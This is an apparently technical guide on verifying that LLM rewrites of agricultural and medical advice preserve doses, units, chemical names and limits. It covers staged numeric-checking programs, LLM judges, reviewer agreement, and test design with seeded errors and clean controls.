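| Ranges that overlap by less than half | yes, with medium confidence |
| Quantities that differ more than twofold | yes, with medium to high confidence |
| Different methods for the same goal | no |
| Different nutrients, such as zinc and iron | no |

The prompt's example of a dangerous conflict is an answer that gives 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water when the expert fact gives 0.5 ml.

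The rules work well for wrong doses, but the last one could cause problems with names. If a rewrite replaced acephate with acetamiprid, the model might treat the instructions as two unrelated facts about different chemicals and report no contradiction. The error would then appear only as one missing fact and one extra fact, so anyone using this method has to check recall and precision too.

Splitting can also separate a number from the chemical it belongs to. The example answer in the prompt divides an instruction about neem oil into four facts, and one of them, "repeat every 7 days", doesn't mention neem oil. That is harmless when there is only one product. In the earlier chilli example, farmers had to wait 3 days after profenofos and 7 days after acephate. If a rewrite swapped the two periods and the facts didn't name the chemicals, the original and the rewrite would produce the same list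 of facts. Each fact should name the chemical, as a dosage record does.

The splitting step is also a kind of LLM rewriting and can introduce changes. In one example that the developers present as a good result, the original advice is to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare after transplanting. The list of facts adds "for rice crop", although the advice doesn't name a crop. Rice is a sensible guess, but a checker that fills in missing details could miss the same fault in a rewrite.

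To measure fidelity with DG-EVAL, an operator would replace the expert facts with facts from the source answer. The choice of reference can determine whether a model's score rises or falls. When the developers trained GPT-4o mini on expert facts, its combined recall and precision score on DG-EVAL rose from 37.2 to 51.8 percent, but its score on FActScore, which checks facts against Wikipedia, fell from 0.72 to 0.68.

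The developers acknowledge that their contradiction check may miss subtle conflicts. They don't report how many planted errors it catches.

### Human reviewers

Three pharmacists reviewed the Bath guidelines and together flagged 55 problems, counting each kind of problem once per subsection. Of these, 36 were each flagged by only one pharmacist. The study still reports high agreement, from 0.87 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both results can be true because most subsections had no apparent problem, and the pharmacists agreed on those by leaving them unmarked.

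Agreement about the problems themselves matters more for a safety check, and one can calculate it from the study's counts. When one pharmacist flagged an omission, the chance that a given colleague had also flagged one in the same subsection was 59 percent. The chance was about 13 percent for additions and 10 percent for changed meanings.

The three pharmacists never all flagged the same changed meaning. At least one of them therefore missed "hypertension" where the original had "hypotension", and at least one either missed "mg" where it had "mg/mL" or recorded the missing "/mL" as an omission instead. All three knew the purpose of the study and were looking for this kind of error.

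If every flag were right and each pharmacist independently had a 10 percent chance of noticing a changed meaning, the three together would find only 27 percent of changed meanings (1 − 0.9³ = 0.27). That estimate is probably too low, because some flags were matters of judgment, such as whether new wording made a side effect sound probable, and a colleague may have seen the change and thought it unimportant. Even so, the pharmacists seem to have missed some errors, so the true error rates could be higher than the study's.

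Reviewers in a study by You and Guo had similar difficulty. They had biomedical degrees and fact-checking experience, and were paid to decide whether summary sentences contained information that wasn't in the abstract. Their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some cases a reviewer had failed to find the supporting sentence.

People can still catch problems that an automatic check would miss. The Bath researchers had misread an earlier recommendation and told GPT-4 to remove the size of infusion bags. Half of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions in the dilution subsections concerned that missing volume. A second model given the same instructions might have accepted the omission as intended. The pharmacy trainees who assessed PharmMT also found errors that changed few or no digits, in directions such as taking a medicine with food or every day except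 Sundays.

Agronomists who reviewed answers for Farmer.Chat agreed more than 90 percent of the time on quantities such as doses and application rates, and less often on advice that depends on local practice. But they were judging whether an answer was right, which is a different task from spotting a difference between two long texts. A reviewer can know the correct dose of a drug and still fail to notice a missing "/mL".

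### What doctors missed in discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that measured what reviewers missed in normal work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers. Doctors reviewed the drafts before signing them. Of the 117 cases analyzed, 58 had LLM drafts.

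| Error in the LLM's drafts | Doctors caught |
|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 |

Drafting from a patient's records involves more than a rewriting pass, but both naturally include expanding abbreviations. A doctor can recognise an invented event because it doesn't fit what happened to the child, but a wrong expansion can read like ordinary medical prose, so the doctor has to check the original abbreviation to find the error. ISMP's examples "MS" and "BIW" pose the same danger, as does "potashac" in the tapioca answer.

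The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not just signing them. Yesil points out that edit counts can't reveal the errors that reviewers leave in, and recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records. The reviewers in the trial rated none of the discrepancies left in the final records as seriously consequential. But the trial had only 22 wrong expansions, all at one hospital, so it could easily have missed a rare dangerous one.

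Human editing can also remove useful content. The urgent-care journal JUCM summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without an LLM's help. Notes the physicians edited from LLM drafts scored better than fully manual ones, but slightly lower on completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). The physicians may have cut details on purpose. Even so, a check for missing doses should run after the last human edit.

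### Matching the check to the change

These results favour a division of labour in which each check handles the changes it is best at finding:

| Change | Most suitable check |
|---|---|
| Different number or unit | a program that compares them exactly |
| Lost denominator, or values swapped between substances | a program that keeps each number with its unit, denominator and substance |
| Different drug or chemical | a program with a list of names, backed by a strong LLM judge |
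| Lost condition or negation, or a softened limit | a strong LLM judge that compares the texts sentence by sentence |
| Doubtful abbreviation in the source answer | a person who knows the shorthand, before the rewrite |

The case for using a program is strongest for numbers. Ordinary software can check whether "10" equals "1" and give the same answer every time, while BLEU, METEOR, PlainQAFact and trained pharmacists have all had trouble with such comparisons. Jones and colleagues also recommend programmed checks, designed with clinicians, because a model may not follow an instruction to check itself.

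A program is less useful when a rewrite changes "do not harvest within 3 days" to "try to avoid harvesting for a few days", or drops "with food", because a list of rules can't cover every way to express a condition. GPT-4o's results on planted errors make a strong model as judge the best available choice for these cases. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured how often a judge notices a softened dose limit. For high-risk products, a person should also read the sentences with such conditions.

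The reviewer needs a narrower task than approving the whole answer. Changes would be easier to see with each condition beside its original wording than in two full pages. Someone who knows the shorthand is most useful before the model has turned abbreviations such as "potashac" into fluent prose.

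## Comparing numbers, units and names with the source answer

A numeric-consistency check is a program that compares the quantities in a source answer with those in its rewrite and reports any that are missing, added or attached to something else. Software can reliably tell 2 from 5, but first it has to find both numbers and work out what each one belongs to. One can build the check in six stages, starting with a few lines of code and adding lists of units, chemicals and limits.

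The chilli instruction from earlier is a good test case. It lists profenofos 50% at 2 ml per litre with a 3-day wait before harvest, and acephate 95% at 1.6 g per litre with a 7-day wait.

### Stage 1: compare the numerals

```
NUM = \d{1,3}(?:,\d{2,3})*,\d{3}(?:\.\d+)?|\d*\.\d+|\d+

numbers(text) = set of values that NUM matches, commas removed
missing = numbers(source) - numbers(rewrite)
added   = numbers(rewrite) - numbers(source)
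```

The first line is a regular expression, a text search pattern that matches whole numbers, decimals and numbers with commas, including the Indian style for a hundred thousand, 1,00,000. If a rewrite changes the amount of profenofos from 2 ml to 5 ml, the program reports 2 as missing and 5 as added.

The comparison has to check for both items missing from the rewrite and items added to it. When Nakajima and Mizuno counted surviving numbers in rewritten abstracts, their program checked only for missing ones. PharmMT, a system that turns doctors' shorthand into plain directions, has two checks, and the simpler one looked only for added numbers. That check would pass an output printed by Li and colleagues, in which the doctor's direction for a nasal spray ended "as needed for 90 days" and PharmMT's version left out the 90 days.

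Small details of the pattern can determine whether the program catches an error. Nakajima and Mizuno's pattern ignores a digit that directly follows a letter, which is sensible for "CO2" in an abstract. But a doctor may write "x90" for 90 days, and the pattern would miss that number. It also can't start a match at a decimal point, so it extracts 5 from ".5 mg". If a rewrite turned ".5 mg" into "5 mg", the program would find a 5 in both texts and miss the tenfold overdose. The pattern above handles both cases.

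Even a good pattern misses any error that leaves the set of numerals unchanged. For example, "1/2 tablet" and "1 to 2 tablets" both contain a 1 and a 2, so they look identical at this stage.

### Stage 2: count repeats and standardise the numbers

A set contains each value only once, so comparing sets of numbers can miss an omitted dose when several doses are equal. One of the advisers' notes in AgriLLM's data recommends 5 grams of borax (spelled "borox"), 5 grams of copper sulphate and 5 grams of zinc sulphate for bananas. If a rewrite left out the copper sulphate, the set would still contain just the number 5. Counting the repeats would show three 5s in the source and two in the rewrite.

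Numbers inside chemical names cause a similar problem. The name of the herbicide 2,4-D adds a 2 and a 4 to the set of numbers, so the program would miss a change in dose from 2 ml to 4 ml unless it counts repeats.

The program also has to recognise different ways of writing one value:

```
"½" -> " 1/2"     "10⁸" -> "10^8"      (before any other clean-up)
"1 1/2", "one and a half" -> 1.5
"one (1)" -> 1, counted once
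"2,5" -> 2.5, only if the service's language uses decimal commas
compare how often each value occurs in the two texts
```

Li and colleagues included several such conversions in PharmMT's rules. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) also compare numbers by value, so "$1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million" and "3.5 percent" matches "3-1/2 percent". They built their program to test "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human writing.

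The program should convert fractions and powers before it runs NFKC, a common clean-up that replaces special characters with plain ones. Nakajima and Mizuno used NFKC on their abstracts, where their clean-up rules also turned 10¹⁶ into 1016. That did little harm in a study of writing style, but it would corrupt a biological pesticide label that gives the spore count as a power of ten. NFKC also turns "1½" into "11/2", or five and a half.

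Digits in other scripts need a separate test. In Python, `\d` matches Bengali and Hindi digits as well as 0 to 9, but in JavaScript it matches only 0 to 9. A JavaScript program using this pattern would find no numbers in either version of an answer written with Bengali digits, and would report that nothing had changed. A safe program rejects any pesticide answer in which it finds no numbers.

Stage 2 still doesn't check units, so it would accept 1.6 mg of acephate in place of 1.6 g, or "2 ml of profenofos" without the "per litre".

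### Stage 3: pair each number with its unit and denominator

```
for each number:
    unit        = the known unit beside it
    denominator = the known unit after "per", "/" or "a"
    unknown word beside the quantity -> HOLD
    convert to base units, e.g. 1 per acre = 2.471 per hectare
compare the two lists of quantities
```

"Hold" is a third result, besides pass and fail. It means that the program can't decide, so the rewrite should not go out on its approval alone. This option is important because a forced choice invites guessing. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, gave eight LLMs questions about painkiller doses and allowed them to answer "ambiguous". On the 42 questions that lacked key information or needed clinical judgement, the models chose that answer between 7 and 79 percent of the time, whereas a program can apply its rule for "hold" every time.

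Free software can do much of the unit comparison. The UnitGraph Verifier, described in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026), compares the quantities in a scientific sentence with those in its summary. It uses the software libraries quantulum to extract quantities and Pint to convert units, then checks whether two quantities have the same physical dimension, such as mass, volume or volume per area. This catches a change from "per litre" to "per acre" or from "mg/ml" to "mg".

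A program should keep the numerator and denominator separate, though. Two millilitres per litre and two grams per kilogram both simplify to 0.002 with no unit. If the program compared only the simplified values, it could treat a spray rate and a seed treatment rate as the same.

Zhang's next test would be too lenient for doses. It reports an error of scale only if two values differ at least tenfold:

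|log₁₀(rewrite ÷ source)| ≥ 1

A change from 2 ml to 5 ml gives 0.4, below the threshold. A per-acre dose that becomes a per-hectare one (a factor of 2.47) and a twice-weekly tablet that becomes a twice-daily one (a factor of 7) also fall below it. Zhang counts smaller changes, such as 24 hours becoming 48, as a different kind of error, but the published pseudocode has no test for them. A dose check should report any difference beyond a small tolerance.

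The program can still miss a swap after this stage. If the rewrite gave profenofos the 7-day wait and acephate the 3-day one, its list of quantities would be identical to the source answer's.

### Stage 4: compare the dosage records

```
for each substance in either text:
    a = its dosage record in the source
    b = its dosage record in the rewrite
    report every field in which a and b differ:
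        strength, amount, unit, denominator,
        route, frequency, duration, conditions
```

PharmMT shows why this stage is necessary. Its token-based check looked for each number from the plain direction in the doctor's direction. This caught invented numbers, but not a dose swapped with a frequency. For example, if "2 tablets 3 times a day" became "3 tablets 2 times a day", the numbers and the daily total of six tablets would still match, but each dose would be 50% larger.

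Li and colleagues therefore added an entity-based check. It uses a model trained to label the parts of a prescription, and it compares dosage with dosage, frequency with frequency, and duration with duration. The two checks gave very different results on 23,237 directions:

| Check | Directions flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 1,390 | 6.0% |
| Entity-based | 4,027 | 17.3% |

The entity-based check is stricter, but its flag count can't be used as an error rate because the paper doesn't report how many of the extra flags were real errors. Some were probably labelling mistakes, since the labelling model scored 0.957 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If it labelled each field correctly about 96 percent of the time, it would label the same field correctly in both texts only about 92 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the score isn't a simple percentage of correct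 labels.

PharmMT's labels also don't include the substance, which is less of a problem when each prescription covers one drug. Farm advice often covers several chemicals, and matching a dose to the nearest name is unreliable. Each name comes before its amount in AgriLLM's mealybug draft but after it in the tapioca draft, where the word right before "75" is "urea", although the 75 kg refers to potash. The program has to determine which order the text follows, and hold the answer if it can't.

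More quantities make the matching harder. Zhang limited the test sentences to three quantities each to keep the matching unambiguous, but the cancer regimen described earlier has about eight. Some instructions don't fit a flat record. One insulin direction that PharmMT got wrong gave 2 units for a blood sugar of 150–200, 4 units for 201–250, and so on up to 10 units. This direction needs a separate record for each range, and a program that can't create those records should hold the direction.

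An LLM could fill in the records instead. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), an LLM extracts clinical values from a written patient history, and the researchers compare them field by field with the original record. This method works better with varied wording, but the LLM might "correct" a value as it extracts it. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a useful safeguard, in which a program checks that every number the LLM extracts from a paper about solar cells appears in that paper.

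### Stage 5: look up every name

```
standard = registry entry for the name    (profenophos -> profenofos)
no exact entry -> HOLD and show similar names to a person
compare standard names in the source and the rewrite
```

The registry lists approved substances with their synonyms and accepted spellings. A finished program would run this lookup before Stage 4, which needs standard names to match the records.

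The program also has to compare the names in the rewrite with those in the source, because a lookup alone would miss a change from acephate to acetamiprid, which are both on the Indian list. Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) use this kind of comparison in *KrishokChat*, a set of Bengali-language test questions about farming. They convert each chemical in a model's answer to a standard name and compare it with the chemicals in the source document. Even when the six models they tested had the right passage, 4 to 7 percent of the answers contained chemical errors that the team classed as hallucinations. Those models were answering questions instead of rewriting text, so the rate for a tone edit could be much lower.

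Chemical names need stricter matching rules than the names of people or organisations. Wang and colleagues count a person's or organisation's name as kept if one distinctive part of it, such as a surname, survives. A similar rule that matched on "sulphate" could count copper sulphate and zinc sulphate as the same substance.

The program should also not correct spelling by itself. It would probably be right to change "ephate" to "acephate", which is two letters longer, but changing "potashac" to "potash" would delete the two letters that are the only remaining trace of "per acre". The program should instead show a person the suggested correction along with the original text.

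For some products, the registry has to include the strength. According to Kousar and colleagues, American labels for the painkiller Tylenol allow up to ten Regular Strength tablets (325 mg each) in 24 hours, but only six Extra Strength tablets (500 mg each). If a rewrite shortened "Tylenol Regular Strength" to "Tylenol", the name would still be in the registry, but a reader with Extra Strength tablets could take ten of them, or 5,000 mg, when the general daily maximum is 4,000 mg.

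### Stage 6: compare negations and limits

After five stages, "do not harvest within 3 days" and "harvest within 3 days" can still look the same, because the number, unit and substance all match. The program needs a record of the limit itself:

| Wording | Action | Limit | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| "do not harvest within 3 days" | harvest | no earlier than 3 days | must |
| "wait at least 3 days before harvesting" | harvest | no earlier than 3 days | must |
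| "try to avoid harvesting for 3 days" | harvest | no earlier than 3 days | should |
| "harvest within 3 days" | harvest | no later than 3 days | must |

Counting the word "not" would raise a false alarm for the second wording, which is a harmless rephrasing of the first. Zhang's verifier compares direction instead. It groups words such as "higher", "elevated" and "greater", and reports an error if the summary uses a word from the opposite group. A dose check could group "up to", "at most" and "no more than" in the same way, and sort words such as "must", "should" and "may" by strength.

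Different kinds of limit, such as single-dose and daily maximums, need separate entries. In one of Kousar and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total was within the 4,000 mg daily maximum. But each dose was twice the 1,000 mg single-dose limit. A check that compared only daily totals would miss this error.

This stage works best as a filter that catches the obvious reversals and sends other sentences with limits or conditions to the LLM judge.

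With all six stages in place, the program would report each of the nine changes to the chilli instruction listed earlier:

| Change | First stage to report it |
|---|---|
| Profenofos at 5 ml instead of 2 ml | 1 |
| Waiting period for acephate omitted | 1 |
| "3 days" softened to "a few days" | 1 |
| "Repeat every ten days" added | 2 |
| Acephate in mg instead of g | 3 |
| "Per litre" dropped | 3 |
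| The two waiting periods swapped | 4 |
| Acetamiprid in place of acephate | 4 |
| "Do not" dropped | 6 |

The registry doesn't come first for any of them, because all the names in that example are valid. It matters more when the source answer is faulty.

### The two AgriLLM sentences

The flawed rewrites that Didwania and colleagues printed as successes make a harder test, because their source answers were already damaged. Here is what each stage would find:

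| Stage | Mealybug answer | Tapioca answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Numerals | 2 and 1 in both: pass | 35, 75 and 90 in both: pass |
| 2. Counts | same: pass | same: pass |
| 3. Units and denominators | 2 ml per acre in both; "per" added before "litre": report | "potashac" not recognised: hold |
| 4. Dosage records | both products keep their amounts: pass | "potashac" has become "potash": report |
| 5. Registry | "ephate" not found: hold | "potashac" not found: hold |
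| 6. Limits | none | none |

In the tapioca answer, a program that skipped the unknown word "potashac" would read the quantities as 35 kg, 75 kg and 90 days, and find the same three in the rewrite. It would report no lost denominator because it had not detected one in the source. The hold rule prevents this. The program could also require every fertiliser rate to have an area or a number of plants, which would stop the source answer before it was rewritten.

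In the mealybug answer, the suspicious profenophos rate passes every stage because it is the same in the draft and the rewrite. A reviewer would probably approve the added "per", so "ephate" is the only sign of a serious problem. If the draft had spelled "acephate" correctly and still given profenophos per acre, comparing the rewrite with the source answer would not have revealed the error.

The hold rule can stop correct rewrites of source text like this. AgriLLM's fipronil draft contains the misspelling "litreer", which Gemini correctly changed to "liter". The program would hold that answer too, so it would stop three of the four printed examples, one of them unnecessarily. An operator can reduce such holds by adding common misspellings to the unit list, but only those with a single plausible reading.

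### A second comparison, for correctness

The profenophos rate shows why a system needs to compare the rewritten answer with the source answer to check fidelity, and with an independent reference to check correctness.

KrishokTech, the Bengali farm-advice system described earlier, has a verifier for the second comparison. An LLM first drafts an answer from passages that the system has retrieved for the farmer's crop. The verifier then examines each numerical dose in the draft. It checks whether the retrieved passages support the dose, and whether the dose is within the range permitted by Bangladesh's agricultural and rice research institutes. If either test fails, it removes the sentence. In the demonstration by Reza and colleagues, a draft for potato blight contained a dose ten times too high, and the verifier removed it. (It caught nearly all the errors that the team inserted into 38 other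 answers.)

A similar test would catch the mealybug error, because the rate is about 1/200 of the Indian list's rate for profenofos on chilli. The crops differ, but a gap that large would justify a hold.

A range check can't replace the comparison with the source answer, because a changed dose can still be within the range. For bollworm on cotton, the Indian list allows 1.5 to 4 ml of profenofos per litre. If a rewrite changed 2 ml to 4 ml, the new dose would pass a range check, but the farmer would use twice what the adviser intended.

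Independent references can also disagree, as the adviser and the university did about calcium chloride on tomatoes. A program can report such a conflict, but an agronomist has to settle it.

A live service usually has no expert answer to a new question, so the correctness check has to rely on labels and official ranges. In a test on past questions, the operator can also use the advisers' recorded answers.

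### False alarms

A check that stops too many good rewrites will annoy the people who review them, and they may start approving everything. Most false alarms come from a few harmless kinds of change:

| Harmless change | Why the program flags it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "0.37" becomes "37%" | different numerals | convert percentages to fractions |
| "14 days" becomes "2 weeks" | different number and unit | convert to base units |
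| "1 tablet" becomes "a tablet" | the 1 is missing | count "a" as 1 before a dose form |
| "5 g, 5 g and 5 g" becomes "5 g each" | two 5s are missing | let the dosage records decide |
| Steps become a numbered list | 1, 2 and 3 are added | remove list numbers first |
| "0422-2453578" loses its hyphen | one number replaces two | compare phone numbers as text |

List numbers can also hide a real error. If a rewrite has a step numbered 2 but has lost the "2" from "2 ml", Stage 1 will still find a 2 in both texts. Removing list numbers before the comparison solves both problems. Ignoring all small numbers would not be a safe solution to either.

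Phone numbers need checking because some of AgriLLM's answers refer farmers to an office or a shop, and a changed digit would be an error. A program that treats a phone number as a quantity would drop its leading zero, so it might not detect that a rewrite had dropped it too.

A checker can reject legitimate unit conversions. Zhang restated the quantities in correct summaries in equivalent forms, such as 500 mmol/L for 0.5 mol/L. The UnitGraph Verifier accepted only 48 percent of 181 such restatements, even though it uses a unit library. Converting between units is simple arithmetic, so the difficulty probably lies in extracting the quantities and pairing them correctly.

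Some operators may want an alarm even when a conversion is correct. Wang and colleagues count "two decades" rewritten as "twenty years" as a change. An auditor reviewed 31 items that their program had flagged and disputed five, two of which were exact conversions. The program can report correct conversions with the unsafe formats rather than with the wrong doses.

### How much difference to allow

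Where the unit is unchanged, the tolerance should be zero, because a rewriting pass has no reason to round a dose. Conversions need a small allowance for rounding, and Zhang's 1 percent is a sensible starting point:

|rewrite − source| ≤ 0.01 × source

This allowance accepts 450 g for a pound (453.6 g) but not 500 g. It should not apply when rounding would move a limit in the unsafe direction.

Allowing a fixed difference between numbers is dangerous for small doses. The cardiovascular study treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than 0.5, which is reasonable for a blood pressure of 120. For a pesticide at 0.5 ml per litre, the same rule would accept 0.9 ml, which is 80 percent too much.

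Flexible matching can also let dose errors through. The solar-cell database accepts a rounded whole number, so "21%" matches 21.3%. For acephate, that rule would accept 2 g for 1.6 g, a 25 percent increase. The database also accepts "548" millivolts for 0.548 volts. A dose check that searched for the digits "500" to match 0.5 mg (500 micrograms), without checking the unit, would also accept 500 mg.

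A percentage tolerance doesn't work for temperatures. Zhang's examples include converting 95 °C to 368.15 kelvin. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so one percent of a refrigerator temperature is nearly three degrees. A medicine label that says to store below 8 °C could become "below 10 °C" and pass the check. Storage temperatures need a tolerance in degrees, and for most labels it should be zero.

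### How good are these programs?

Wang and colleagues tested their program on real rewrites. Two AI systems, one of which had written the program, compared samples of its results with the texts. Between 84 and 100 percent of its flags were right, and it found 93 to 95 percent of the changes. These figures are rough because no person checked the AI systems' judgments and the samples had only 40 and 20 pairs of texts. The program looked for lost or altered items but not added ones.

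The prompt for one humanizer model told it to keep every fact, number, name and quotation unchanged. Comparing its rewrites of US government texts with the originals showed that four versions of the model each altered or dropped 5 to 7 of 247 numbers, or 2 to 3 percent. Humanizing is a heavier edit than fixing tone, but the result shows that numbers still need checking even when the prompt says to preserve them.

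Zhang's results are less favourable to simple programs. The test set has 1,500 summaries of scientific sentences, some correct and some with planted errors, and each method had to name the type of error. The scores combine false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect:

| Method | All types | Wrong unit | Tenfold or larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantulum and Pint alone | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| UnitGraph Verifier | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
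| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The LLMs did far better than the programs, even on units and scale. The test may slightly favor Claude, because a smaller Claude model wrote the summaries and Opus 4.7 decided the disputed labels. But GPT-5.5 did almost as well, so this bias can't explain the gap between the LLMs and the programs.

The programs' task was also harder than a dose check, because they had to handle units from biology, materials science and computing. A service that advises on a few dozen products can list every unit and name it expects. Even so, these results are a good reason to run a strong LLM judge alongside the program, including for numbers. The program is still useful because it applies the same rule every time, shows which field differs, and can hold an answer when it finds a word it doesn't recognise. It is also fast enough to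 run on every answer, as KrishokTech's verifier took a median of about 5 milliseconds.

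## Designing a test and deciding how large it must be

Two numbers determine how many altered instructions reach readers. The change rate is the share of rewrites that alter the instruction, and the miss rate is the share of those alterations that the check lets through. An operator should measure them separately, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other. A service with a useless check could still deliver no wrong doses for a month if the rewriting model altered none, and the operator would not discover the problem until the model changed.

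### Choosing the answers

A test of the rewriting pass should start from source answers that the service produced, including badly written ones, because a low change rate on polished text is weak evidence about call-centre notes. Nelson and Wright (2026), in *Beyond GPT-4*, point out that the University of Bath team tested GPT-4 on professionally edited guidelines, while hospitals often write their local ones under time pressure.

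A simple random sample would contain mostly easy answers. The operator should therefore draw extra answers with features that are likely to cause trouble: decimals, ranges, two substances, rare units, garbled wording, and each language that the service uses. The overall rate then has to reflect how common each group is in real traffic. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Source answers | Share of traffic | Tested | Changed | Change rate |
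|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, one substance | 80% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Clean, two substances | 12% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Garbled | 8% | 500 | 20 | 4% |

There were 26 changes in the test's 1,500 rewrites, or 1.7 percent. Weighted by traffic, the rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.12 × 1% + 0.08 × 4%, or 0.6 percent. Garbled answers make up 8 percent of live traffic but would cause more than half of the changes there.

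Some evidence supports testing poor input as a separate group. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes an audit of 501 medical web texts that a model had rephrased, 167 from each of three collections. When a source was thin or noisy, the model sometimes invented a fluent clinical story.

A new service has no past answers, but it can generate some by running real questions through its own system. KrishokChat, the set of Bengali test questions described earlier, includes 1,000 from farmers. Reza and colleagues collected 300 in interviews with smallholders in two districts and took the rest from Facebook groups and a farming website. They also wrote their other test questions in six dialects, keeping every chemical name, dose, unit and numeral identical. The same method would work for source answers. If two versions of an instruction have the same quantities but different change rates,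 the language is probably the reason.

The operator needs one set of answers for tuning the prompt and another for the final measurement, because the prompt may work well only on the answers used to tune it. Reza and colleagues split most of their material before making the dialect versions, so all versions of an item stayed in the same set. Otherwise the final test would contain near copies of answers the developers had already seen.

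### Running the pass as the service runs it

The test should use the same prompt, model version, settings and length limit as production, and include any program that edits the text afterwards. A test that adds "keep all quantities" to the prompt would measure a different rewriting pass.

Each input also needs to be run more than once, even at temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that this setting reduces variation but does not eliminate it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24 percent of repeated runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9 percent. Outputs with different wording can still contain the same dose, so these figures show only that a single run can miss some of the outputs a model produces.

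Repeated runs are less informative than new answers, though. If a model drops "per acre" from a garbled note once, it will probably do so again. Suppose an operator rewrites each of *n* answers *m* times. The results are worth about as much as this many independent rewrites:

effective number = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how similar the results of repeated runs on the same answer are. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the runs all succeed or fail together. With 300 answers, ten runs each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 3,000 rewrites provide about as much information as 545 independent ones.

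Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty of LLM tests with a method that accounts for such groups. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this calculation, the resulting margin of error can be more than three times the usual one. Tripling the margin of error has the same effect as dividing the sample size by nine. Three runs per answer are a reasonable default, with more for garbled answers and dangerous products. Beyond that, the money is better spent on testing new answers than on more runs.

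### Separating old errors from new ones

Reviewers should also judge the source answers themselves, mixed with the rewrites and without labels, against an expert answer or the product label. This comparison arm keeps the operator from blaming the rewriting pass for errors that were already there, such as the profenophos rate in the mealybug answer. The results for 1,000 invented answers might look like this:

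| | Rewrite correct | Rewrite wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Source answer correct** | 960 | 6 |
| **Source answer wrong** | 2 | 32 |

Of the 38 answers that were wrong after the rewriting pass, 32 were already wrong before it. The pass introduced six errors and corrected two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An operator who checked only the rewrites would see all 38 errors and might conclude that the pass was dangerous.

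KrishokTech's developers used this kind of paired comparison to test whether limiting a search to the farmer's crop kept out passages about other crops. The limit improved the results for 25 of 400 questions and worsened none. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in ten million tries.

The comparison arm can't replace checking each source answer directly against its rewrite, because a rewrite that changed one wrong dose to another would still count among the 32.

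Removing labels is not enough to blind reviewers, because they can usually identify the rewrite by its better grammar. The operator can reduce this problem by giving reviewers the dosage records instead of the full texts, but someone then has to check that the records are accurate.

### Who decides what counts

In the Bath results, one pharmacist often flagged a problem that the others didn't, so a test needs several reviewers and a rule for combining their judgments. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two doctors independently reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had found in LLM-written hospital summaries. At least one doctor considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. Counting every omission that either doctor considered meaningful, instead of requiring both to agree, would therefore nearly double the reported number.

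For doses, a sensible rule is that any reviewer can flag a problem and another person settles disagreements. In a paper by You and Guo, a third reviewer decided when two disagreed about a sentence. The operator should set the rule before seeing the results.

Planting known errors among the texts would show how many the reviewers miss. KrishokTech's developers did something similar when they gave three blinded raters 50 answers, including three from a version without safeguards. The raters judged all three of those answers dangerous. Three planted answers are too few to measure the reviewers' miss rate precisely, but adding 30 would take little extra work.

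Reviewers also need a severity scale, since omitting an 80-day wait before harvesting onions is far worse than writing "1.0 mg" instead of "1 mg". Specialists might give 100 points to a change that could injure someone or destroy a crop, 10 to a change that puts a dose outside its approved range without that risk, and 1 to an unsafe format. These values are a matter of judgment, and adding them up can mislead, because 100 formatting errors would score the same as one change that could injure someone. The operator should report the number of changes in each class and set a separate limit for the most serious class.

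Nelson and Wright recommend including the people who use the documents, such as the nurses who read the Injectable Medicines Guide. A pharmacist can judge how much harm a wrong dose would do, but a nurse can better show which dose she would actually prepare.

### Seeded errors and clean controls

To measure a check's miss rate, the operator puts known mistakes, called seeded errors, into correct texts and counts how many the check misses. The test also needs clean controls, unaltered texts that the check should let through, because a check that rejected every text would have a miss rate of zero.

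Reza and colleagues tested their KrishokTech dose verifier this way, although it checks whether a dose is correct, not whether a rewrite preserved it. They inserted 118 dosage errors into copies of 38 answers they had already verified and kept the originals as controls. The verifier caught 114 of the errors and rejected none of the originals.

It did less well on a larger set built from 88 passages of official guidance, where it caught 296 of 350 errors, or about 85 percent. An appendix gives the results by type:

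| Seeded error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Dose too high | 76 of 76 |
| Dose too low | 67 of 67 |
| Wrong chemical | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 73% |
| Invented waiting period before harvest | 65% |

The verifier therefore caught all 143 wrong amounts but only 153 of the other 207 errors, or 74 percent. Its overall detection rate of 85 percent depends on the mix of errors in the test, so adding more overdoses would have raised the rate without improving the verifier.

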